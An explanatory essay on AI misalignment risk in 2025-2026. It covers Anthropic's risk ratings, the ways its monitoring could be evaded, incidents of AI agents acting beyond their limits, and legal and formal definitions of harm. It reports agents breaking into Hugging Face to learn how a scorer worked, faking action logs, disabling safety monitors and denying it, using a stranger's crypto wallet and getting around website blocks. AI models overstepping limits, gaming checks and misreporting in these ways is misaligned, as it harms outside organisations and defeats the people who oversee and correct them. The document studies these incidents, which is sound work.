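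Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The rating concerns the risk that a model doing much of an AI company's work might tamper with the company's systems or decisions and so make a later catastrophe more likely. It could do safety research badly on purpose, sabotage a few important experiments, plant weaknesses in code, or corrupt the data used to train its successors. It could also copy itself to an outside server or run an unmonitored copy inside the company.

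The threat model includes harm that the model does not intend, if the harm is a side effect of an action plainly against the developer's wishes. It excludes misuse and honest mistakes. In the hospital case, it would cover the agent that suspected a server might serve a ward and shut it down without checking, but not the agent that never saw the label. Shah and colleagues are stricter and require that the system knowingly cause the harm.

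Anthropic describes how recklessness alone could lead Mythos Preview to cause a catastrophe, without any intent to do so. The model might bypass a security restriction to finish a job and leave a permanent vulnerability, or it might start an unmonitored copy of itself because its permissions were blocking the work. Anthropic considers such an outcome possible but unlikely.

The rating is about catastrophes, so it is of little use for judging ordinary damage. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs running on Anthropic's computers. The monitoring system flagged both incidents, but a later filter that focuses on the most dangerous kinds of action did not pass them on to a researcher. Anthropic released the model only to a small set of customers and urged them not to use it where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse damage.

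The case for "very low" depends partly on the finding that the model has no significant *coherent misaligned goals*, meaning unwanted aims that shape its behaviour across most situations. The reasoning runs like this:

1. A model with such goals would have to hide them throughout testing and everyday use.
2. Mythos Preview is poor at hiding things. When researchers gave it a secret second task, it completed the task unnoticed while writing long reasoning about 3.8 per cent of the time. Earlier models almost never managed it.
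3. The model would therefore have given itself away, and it hasn't.

Anthropic has only moderate confidence in this conclusion. A model could deliberately do badly in tests of secrecy, though Anthropic thinks that unlikely. A fault that appears only in rare circumstances could also escape notice. To test this, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's auditors missed the fault, but its monitoring system caught it.

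A post from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, examines whether such an assessment would have detected a misaligned model. The post also says that current assessments are not critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If that is right, much of the reassurance about Mythos Preview comes from its limited capabilities and will shrink as models improve.

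The model may also have detected when Anthropic was testing it. In about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of tests, researchers found internal signs that it was considering whether it was being tested. When they suppressed those signs, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially following harmful instructions. Deception and power-seeking changed little, which is mild evidence against a treacherous turn in this model.

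### How the monitoring could fail

Anthropic's other main defence is to catch bad actions after they happen. An older model, Opus 4.6, reads most of the work that agents do inside the company, and researchers look at about 50 suspicious sessions a week. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks trying to evade this monitoring. The monitoring caught 14 of 15 attacks that a model had written, but almost none that used the best strategy a human had found. Anthropic's confidence depends on Mythos Preview having no information about such weaknesses and being unable to work them out. By the safeguard test, the danger would change in kind once a model could work them out.

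Anthropic also expects that a model which attacked once would attack again, giving the monitor another chance to catch it. Its calculation assumes that the model has many opportunities to attack and the same small probability of attacking at each. Under these assumptions, the chance of exactly one attack is at most 37 per cent. When it is that high, the chance of no attack is also 37 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 26 per cent. Anthropic therefore says the model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

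The figures are correct but less comforting than they seem. At that probability, 58 per cent of the models that ever attack do so exactly once, and the share is higher at any lower probability. Repeated attempts help the defender against a model that misbehaves fairly often, but offer little protection against a very rare action that does irreversible harm the first time.

### The rating rises

Anthropic kept the "very low" rating for several months. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, states that the company had given this rating to Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and that Opus 5 had no new worrying traits. Six days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests.

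On 1 September, in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after those disclosures, as discussed in its August *Risk Report* (2026). That report covers Mythos 5, so the estimate seems to have risen for a model that had not itself changed, and the earlier rating partly reflected what Anthropic did not yet know. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its analysis that abilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale, which would undermine any forecast based on the previous model.

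The rating was still "low" in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. It stayed low for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agreed with the rating but complained that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes".

OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that Astra is the most capable model it has broadly released and the first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety rules. At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI does not rate the overall risk from misalignment or say whether Astra carries more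 of it than Sol.

Flags in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks halved, which suggests that the rate of bad actions in the formula fell. But the harm that one bad action could do has grown, and its chance of success has probably grown too, because Astra is harder to monitor. If the share of bad actions that escape the monitors rose from 5 to 10 per cent, that would cancel the benefit of halving the rate. OpenAI responded by monitoring Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools.

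In Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI vice-president Amelia Glaese said that models need to be more trustworthy as they do more on their own. That trustworthiness may be getting harder to check. Transformer reported that her colleague Tomek Korbak was "deeply worried" that models' written reasoning reveals less than it used to, and that he said OpenAI had no good substitute for monitoring it.

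### Marking one's own work

Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models they assess. A poor rating could delay a product, and outsiders see only what the company publishes. Parts of Anthropic's risk update are redacted. The update also does not define its rating of "very low" as a probability, so no later event could clearly show that the rating was wrong.

Anthropic has nevertheless published a good deal that reflects badly on it. In about 8 per cent of the reinforcement-learning episodes used to train Mythos Preview, a technical error gave the scoring program access to the model's private reasoning. This might have taught the model to write reasoning that would score well, and Anthropic does not know how much effect it had. Anthropic also said in the first version of the update that it had an achievable path to keeping risks low, but three days later it limited that claim to the kinds of failure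 it had already found in Mythos Preview.

Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR, an outside reviewer, questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Outside reviewers can find errors in a company's reasoning, but they still have to rely on the company for most of the evidence.

Independent assessors would still have difficulty measuring rare behaviour. Anthropic put the final version of Mythos Preview through about 2,300 test sessions, based on about 1,150 scenarios, and found none in which it did something destructive and failed to disclose it fully. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.13 per cent, which would produce about 1,300 such cases in a million similar tasks. The scenarios were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so the rate in normal use is probably lower, but the test does not show how much lower.

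Tests can also miss the situations where problems appear. Before letting its staff use Mythos Preview as an agent, Anthropic held it back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of checks. The team found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in long sessions on networked computers that the team had struggled to imitate in its tests.

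## What agents did in real systems in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly acted without permission on other people's computers. Most of the serious publicly known cases began inside AI companies, during tests or training. The companies have described many of these cases, and outside researchers have investigated the largest.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted a series of cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw, and no other, to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and let many of them run for days. To measure their full ability, it switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. It meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from one another.

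Some of the tasks were probably impossible. By OpenAI's count, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass, and on 8 July they began leaving messages for one another in a software service that they all used. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened next. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the service as a message board and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Some agents took on the job of coordinating hundreds of others.

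On 10 July an agent found working login details for Hugging Face accounts exposed on the internet. Over the next three days, about 700 agents took part in an attack on the company's systems. They ran their own code on 41 of its machines, downloaded four private collections of source code, and obtained passwords and some internal data. OpenAI says the attack had no effect on its own customers' data.

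Early on 12 July many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. The investigators could not find out why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, so its security staff cannot have ended the attack on purpose.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the hidden text for any task, and could have submitted it without attacking anyone. They held back because they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached by the wrong route. Hundreds of agents broke into a company to get past this check, but OpenAI had not set one up.

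### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the tests, and says the agents tried to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues put more emphasis on the agents' interest in the scorer. They examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned getting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or the records of earlier attempts. About 60 seemed to be motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 by solutions.

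Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to damage Hugging Face. Stolen answers would help an agent only on the tasks they covered, but knowing how cheating is detected could help it cheat on any task. The agents were looking for a method that would work on every task. Some also practised faking entries in the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small trials, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, with very little about fooling people. But people use the same records to investigate incidents, so faked entries could mislead them too.

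The evidence about motives is fairly weak. The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading and did not have time to check its motive labels in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. They took no payment from OpenAI, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, and OpenAI set the dates they could investigate. OpenAI has given its own account, but it has an obvious interest in calling the attack a by-product.

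In the transcripts, many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the limits of their task. One of them continued, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join the attack because it was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to his data because it considered this social engineering. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none in which an agent did so.

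This case differs from the getaway driver's because the agents chose the break-in as a means to an end, rather than causing it as a side effect. They were more like a student who breaks into the examiner's office to read the marking scheme. He knows he shouldn't, but he doesn't want to hurt anyone. Whether the agents had harmful intent therefore depends on whether breaking into a company's computers is itself a harm to people. If it isn't, the attack was at most reckless about the harm that might follow.

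### Why so many agents joined

Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. The attackers were a small share of all the agents that OpenAI launched. If OpenAI launched 20,000, for example, 700 attackers would be 3.5 per cent. This low share is a poor guide to what the other agents would have done, because most of them may never have found the message board.

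OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Tasks that no model had solved made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to take part.

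Training had encouraged some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, although the site had no function for this. It took control of the computer to change the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that agents probed systems outside their limits more and more often during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio later offered a similar explanation in an essay of 11 September. He wrote, in a passage that appears in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, that a scorer that does not see the cheating still gives the reward, which makes cheating more likely next time.

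About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models do not seem to have differed much in size, since OpenAI described the research model as "comparable in scale" to Sol. The percentages do not show that agents running on Sol were less likely to attack, because OpenAI has not published how many agents it launched on each model. Two other kinds of scale clearly mattered: how long the agents worked unsupervised and how many copies there were.

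The attack is the best real evidence so far for the argument that many copies can do things that one cannot. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot learn how the scorer works from its own submission. Agents near the end of their time volunteered on the message board to submit and have information about the scorer sent back to the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. They are less sure how much the coordination helped, since the agents never found the general method of cheating they were looking for.

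Amodei's doubt that good AI systems would catch bad ones also looks better supported after July. Any of about 1,200 agents could have tried to alert a person, but the investigators found none that did. Nearly all were copies of the same model, so whatever stopped one probably stopped the others too.

Individual agents were often confused. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them, and some wrongly thought the company might host the scorer. Others incorrectly predicted when their machines would next restart. Yet their efforts pushed in the same direction for days. This behavior differs from both Omohundro's single-minded robot and the erratic industrial accident that Hägele and colleagues envisioned.

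### Cases at other companies and on other tasks

Like OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic had such cases. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across ten of 122 runs of AISI's cyber tests. Some safeguards were off, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic's models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests.

Many of the other public cases come from OpenAI, which now keeps a page of them. Four that it published in October had taken place in June:

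- A model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found somebody's cryptocurrency wallet and used it to buy something it needed for its task. Its reasoning raised the question of permission, then answered that the details were public, that the money seemed abandoned and that somebody would probably steal it anyway.
- A model that had to search for public information got into an organisation's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data. It did not tell the evaluators.
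- An internal model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had at first blocked its request. Its reasoning questioned the ethics of this at several stages, but it carried on. The AI model that marked the task did not consistently flag the behaviour.
- An agent that knew it was not allowed to use the web used outside services to get round the ban. It went on developing this method after it had found another way to answer, and even after it had finished the task.

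In three of these cases the agent was clearly trying to complete a task, and the harm was to someone's money, systems or data. The fourth case fits OpenAI's idea of a by-product less well, because the agent kept working after the task was over, which could not help complete it. It may have continued out of a habit that training had rewarded, without any further goal, but the published facts are not enough to tell.

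Other cases were closer to nuisance than to attack. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* describes a model that had to list lakes above a certain size and found the right answer by itself. The task also required a source from the web, so the model put its own file online to cite. Agents looking for public information also tried to get past protections on US government websites, including the Census Bureau's. OpenAI says the government data they reached was public. Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control* reports that OpenAI also found at least 53 cases in which an agent took an image from a ChatGPT user's activity and moved it elsewhere. The users had agreed to let OpenAI train models on their data, but OpenAI accepts that this did not justify what the agents did.

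In October, an unusually forceful instruction led AI agents to attack the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory Labs, a research company, wanted to see what agents do when a task has no solution. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics test, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website, according to the Russian-language site AndreyEx. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests, about five a minute per agent, to an address that Epoch AI had set up as a test. They also sent 487 messages to Epoch AI's staff through a special channel, and sometimes posed as employees or auditors.

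Trajectory Labs found this in its logs, told Epoch AI the next morning and moved the experiment to a copy of the website. Some agents recognised the copy and got back to the real site. Nobody had told them to break in or impersonate anyone, but their instructions treated failure as unacceptable and, in effect, told them they could not hand the problem to a person. GPT-5 cheated much less on impossible coding tasks when it was allowed to do that. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this independently.

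Agents have also crossed limits in ordinary work. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that during two internal coding jobs in early October, OpenAI's agents switched off or removed systems for detecting misbehaviour, and one of them then denied it. According to a column in Mint, that agent had acknowledged in its reasoning that the monitoring was gone, so ignorance cannot explain the denial. OpenAI said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation". It is considering whether the agents followed other instructions too eagerly or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Clearer instructions might fix the first problem but would probably not fix the second.

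### Whether "rogue" is the right word

Much of the press called the agents "rogue", which suggests they had turned against their owner. The agents used the computing space of a customer of the company Modal during the attack, and a Modal executive also spoke of "the rogue agent". His remark appears on the blog of the programmer Willison (2026), who files the case under "accidental cyberattacks". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

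People who dislike the word have a good case. OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, switched off safeguards and set them impossible tasks. In May, an internal team had also noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym tests, but they advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the shared service until it went down. OpenAI took it offline, made some repairs and let the tests resume two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

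OpenAI also reports that agents are over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems in ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and software that its customers use. If this preliminary result holds, the same model can be dangerous or fairly safe depending on how its developer sets it up. Calling an agent "rogue" would then wrongly blame the machine for a company's poor precautions.

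California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, made a similar point when he sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has yet tested his claims. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said his company strongly believed that there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

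Loose confinement explains much of what happened, but it does not make the agents safe. If a farmer leaves a gate open and his bull gets out, the farmer is to blame and the bull hasn't rebelled, but people in the lane are in just as much danger. One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last.

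The comparison with a bull also has limits, because a bull does not know whose field it is in, while many of the agents had written that they were out of bounds before they went on. "Accidental" is a fair description of the attack for OpenAI, which did not want it, but a poor description of what the agents did, since they chose each step. Better barriers may not work for long. Trajectory Labs put a barrier between its agents and Epoch AI's website, and some of the agents got around it.

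Many future operators will also leave their agents loosely confined. OpenAI has its own security staff and more experience with AI agents than almost any of its customers. A small firm that connects an agent to its accounts and email will make more mistakes, although it will probably run fewer agents and give them easier work. A safe system would have to tolerate some carelessness, just as seat belts protect a driver who sometimes looks at the radio.

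By the safeguard test, the danger changed in kind if the barriers that held earlier agents failed because the new agents were more capable. Greater capability probably explains part of the failure. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the shared service, and OpenAI told Axios that its models had advanced faster than it expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. But OpenAI also blamed insufficient security controls. It had given many agents the same login details for the shared service, which would be poor practice with any software. Nobody has published a test of weaker models behind the same barriers, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to more capable agents rather than weak security.

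### What incident counts can and can't show

Several organisations keep running totals of AI agent incidents. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists cases from any company in which an agent took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR scores each case for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to conceal its actions. By June 2026 the catalogue listed 44 cases, and in 25 of them the agent did some of both. Other organisations' totals use very different definitions.

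| Who counts | What goes into the total | Total |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Agents' steps that were clearly against the user's intention | 44 by June 2026 |
| OpenAI, as reported by Financiarul | Unauthorised behaviour by its own agents | 19 by October 2026 |
| California's attorney general, as reported by The Vanguard USA | Alleged "cyber incidents" involving OpenAI's agents | At least 80 |
| The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, as reported by Mint | Reports of AI systems ignoring instructions, bypassing safeguards, inventing consent or acting against users' intentions | Over 1,600 in 2026 |

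The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, has by far the largest total, partly because it covers such a wide range of events. It could count both an assistant that ignores a request to stop editing a file and an attack by hundreds of agents. A catalogue that lists the Hugging Face attack as one incident gives it the same weight as a single agent that used somebody's wallet. If US officials' new term, "control incident", comes into general use, compilers will at least have a common unit for counting.

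An incident is counted in these totals only if it leaves a trace, somebody notices and reports it, and a compiler decides that it qualifies. Many are not noticed or reported. OpenAI discovered three of its four June cases only in August or September. Outside researchers reported another case in early September, in which OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI already knew about it but had not told the public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* that it had considered the case similar to ones it had already shared, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

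Reporting has since become much easier. Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected incident, and the company has promised to publish straightforward cases within six working days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It is also searching about 50 petabytes of data for unrequested activity on other people's systems, and has already informed more than a hundred organisations, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. These changes will almost certainly raise the reported totals, even if the agents' behaviour stays the same. For example, if 30 incidents happen every month and people report one in ten this year and one in two next year, the monthly count will rise from three to 15.

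The date an incident becomes public can also mislead. Most of the 19 cases on OpenAI's page happened in May or June, but the company found or published them months later. A chart by publication date would therefore show incidents increasing in the autumn. Plotting the cases by when they happened would show a peak in early summer, but that would be misleading too, because there has been less time to discover later cases.

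Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate, which also requires the number of tasks that agents carried out without incident. If incidents double while companies run four times as many agents, the rate per agent halves. AISI's figures are a rare exception because they include the total number of runs. Unsanctioned actions occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, but these were cyber tests with some safeguards off, so the figure is weak evidence of how an agent that books flights would behave.

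Developers could publish how often problems occur when their own systems are in real use, but their tests don't measure this. In a post of 3 December, OpenAI described how it uses AI agents to search for bad behaviour in its models. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*, the results depend on these agents' access and resources and do not show how often problems occur in real use.

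Incidents are also a poor guide to more capable systems. The July attack shows what one model did behind one set of barriers. A stronger model might have cheated less because it could solve more of the tasks legitimately, or it might have attacked more successfully and faked its records well enough to escape notice. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. METR wants future investigations to cover both, as The Decoder reports, and says a full one could take weeks or months. In November OpenAI agreed to give METR and three other outside groups access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

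### Harm through the number of users

A system can also do harm on a large scale without breaking into anything. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this is roughly 1.2 million people a week.

The estimate does not measure harm the model causes. Many of these people would have been in the same distress without the model, and some may have felt better after the conversation or followed its advice to call a helpline. To measure the model's effect, researchers would have to compare its users with similar people who did not use it, or compare users who received different versions of its answers.

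Even a small effect would matter with so many people. If the answers made things worse for one in 1,000 of them, about 1,200 people would be harmed each week. If the answers also helped two in 1,000, the model would do more good than harm overall, but those 1,200 people would still be worse off.

The danger here depends almost entirely on how many people use the model. It can do harm without tools, long periods of unsupervised work or exceptional ability, and with ten times as many users in the same circumstances it would do ten times as much. This is a change in degree, but it can be sudden. If a developer makes a chatbot slightly more agreeable, its answers to all 1.2 million people change at once, whereas a thousand counsellors would be unlikely to pick up the same bad habit on the same day.

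A list of agents that broke rules would probably leave out this kind of harm, because the chatbot may have followed every instruction it received. A bereaved family would also find it very hard to prove that a different answer would have prevented the death.

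## How researchers and governments define serious risk without intent

What people report and try to prevent depends on how they define serious risk. A list of broken rules leaves out a chatbot's harm to distressed users. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, so a count of deaths leaves it out. Some definitions depend on what the system was trying to do or what it knew. Others depend on who should answer for the harm, how large the harm is, or whether the system crossed a limit people had set.

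### Formal definitions of intention

In the hospital case, investigators change one fact and see whether the agent still cuts off the monitors. Computer scientists have tried to make this kind of test exact. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner start from the idea that, roughly, a person intends an outcome if he would have acted differently had the action not affected that outcome. The getaway driver would still have driven on if his car could have passed through the pedestrian, so he did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner work out what a machine would have done in the imaginary case by assuming that it always picks the action with the best expected result by its own measure of value.

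They define blame separately, as a number from 0 to 1, by comparing the action with an alternative:

Blame = extra probability of the harm × (N − extra cost of the alternative) ÷ N

The extra probability is how much more likely the action made the harm, based on what the agent believed beforehand. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the cost of the alternative reduces the blame. If there are several alternatives, the score is the highest blame that any of them gives.

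Suppose the hospital agent thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the server feeds a ward's monitors. Checking first would remove the risk at a cost of 2, and N is 100. If the agent shuts the server down without checking, its blame for the patient's death is 0.1 × 98 ÷ 100, or about 0.1. A more capable agent has worked out what the server does and is 99 per cent sure that the monitors will stop working. If it shuts the server down anyway, its blame is about 0.97. The second agent's blame is about ten times higher because it knew more, even though the aim and the harm are the same in both cases.

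The formula doesn't mention intention, so an agent can deserve nearly full blame for a death it did not intend. But it deserves no blame for any deaths it caused if it reasonably believed that the server could not affect a ward, because the extra probability is then zero. The size of N is a matter of judgement. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob deserves hardly any blame for doing nothing if N is low, but nearly full blame if N is very high.

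Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found that the earlier definition of intention can wrongly count an agent as intending something it doesn't believe it can influence. Under their own definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would be just as happy with some other action, provided that action were guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still light the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

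Lawyers sometimes count a nearly certain side effect as "indirect intent". Ward and colleagues exclude such side effects, so their definition of intent roughly matches purpose, the highest-ranked mental state, but it includes the means used to reach a goal. In one of their examples, a robot that fetches coffee resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. It intends to resist, because it would not do so if it were sure to stay on. If it resisted by locking an engineer in a cupboard, it would intend that too, although its only goal is to fetch coffee. Scalding somebody on the way to the table would be an unintended side effect.

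On this definition, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 probably intended the break-in, because most of them would presumably have waited if they had been sure that waiting would get them the same access. But they didn't intend to make the company's staff spend a week on repairs, because a guarantee that waiting would also lead to a week of repairs would have given them no reason to wait.

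Ward and colleagues define intention in two ways, one based on the agent's beliefs and the other only on its behaviour. They use the behavioural version to infer the intentions of language models. The two versions are equivalent if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning roughly that it reliably adapts to get the best result whatever changes around it. Current agents are too erratic to meet that condition, so the behavioural test would give investigators the share of runs in which an agent fits the definition, rather than a yes or no.

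### Google DeepMind's four categories

Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks in order to group together harms that the same kind of precaution would prevent. They accept that the groups overlap and don't cover everything. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes happen because the world is complicated, and structural risks come from incentives and culture.

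The word "adversary" fits misalignment badly because an adversary looks for weaknesses in safeguards. Under the broad sense of "knowingly" used to define it, misalignment includes instinctive biases, which don't look for weaknesses, and systems that make no attempt to hide what they do.

The right precautions depend on the category. Against mistakes, Shah and colleagues suggest making the system more capable, keeping it away from jobs with extreme stakes, checking its actions with a separate program and releasing it in stages. Against misalignment, they suggest treating the system as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring. If the hospital agent didn't know what the server did, a more capable version might have known and left it running. If the agent knew and went ahead anyway, greater capability would not help. An operator who can't tell which happened should take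 both sets of precautions.

At least one important kind of harm seems to fit none of the four categories. Suppose a company deliberately trains a chatbot to keep lonely people talking all night because it earns more that way. The users haven't misused the chatbot, and it does what its developer wanted, so it isn't misaligned. The harm isn't a mistake, because the company knows about the effect. The harm isn't structural either, because the company could prevent it by changing its behaviour.

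### Who should answer for the harm

In *TASRA*, a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, Critch and Russell (2023) classify risks by the intentions of a system's makers, not those of the system. The first type, *diffusion of responsibility*, covers harm to which so many people contributed that nobody is uniquely accountable. Harm is *bigger than expected* if the makers expected little effect on society, as with a research prototype that leaks, and *worse than expected* if they expected a large benefit but caused a large harm. Makers show *wilful indifference* when they foresee widespread harm as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence and go ahead anyway. The last two types are deliberate use as a weapon, by criminals or by states.

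Nobody wants the harm in four of these six types. An investigator can apply the types without knowing how a model works inside, but does have to find out what its makers expected. The company with the addictive chatbot, for example, clearly shows wilful indifference. OpenAI's July tests were not supposed to affect anyone outside the company, so the attack looks like the "bigger than expected" type. It would look more like wilful indifference if the staff who saw the warning signs in May and June had understood them and gone ahead anyway.

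In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin note that liability often depends on what the person who caused the harm intended. If AI programs have no intentions, a company might escape liability by giving an employee's job to a program. Ayres and Balkin therefore want courts to judge the program's behaviour by objective standards, which depend less on anyone's state of mind, and to hold the people who design, deploy and use it responsible. A court might presume that these people intended the foreseeable consequences, require them to take reasonable care, or make them pay for harm whether or not they were careless.

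American judges have long had a rough formula for reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose an AI agent wrongly deletes a live database once in 1,000 jobs, a company gives it 500 jobs a year, and each deletion costs customers £400,000. The expected loss is £200,000 a year. If nightly backups would prevent nearly all of that loss for £20,000, the company is negligent if it doesn't make them. The court doesn't need to know whether the agent misread a label or knew what it was deleting.

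This is the most workable of the approaches for ordinary accidents, but it becomes weaker as the possible harm grows. A company worth £50 billion can't lose more than that, so if its system could do £500 billion of damage, the company would bear at most a tenth of the cost and would have too little reason to prevent it. An extreme disaster could also leave no working courts to award damages. For harm on that scale, governments need rules that apply beforehand.

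### How large the harm is

Legislators have mostly defined serious risk by its effects. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the term *systemic risk* for a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale, for example through the many products that companies build on one model.

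Read strictly, the words "specific to" exclude any danger that a much weaker model would pose equally. European legislators therefore wrote into the law something close to the claim that danger changes in kind, at least by the new-route test. They also counted reach as a source of risk in itself, which few other definitions do.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is more concrete. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of these things:

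- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

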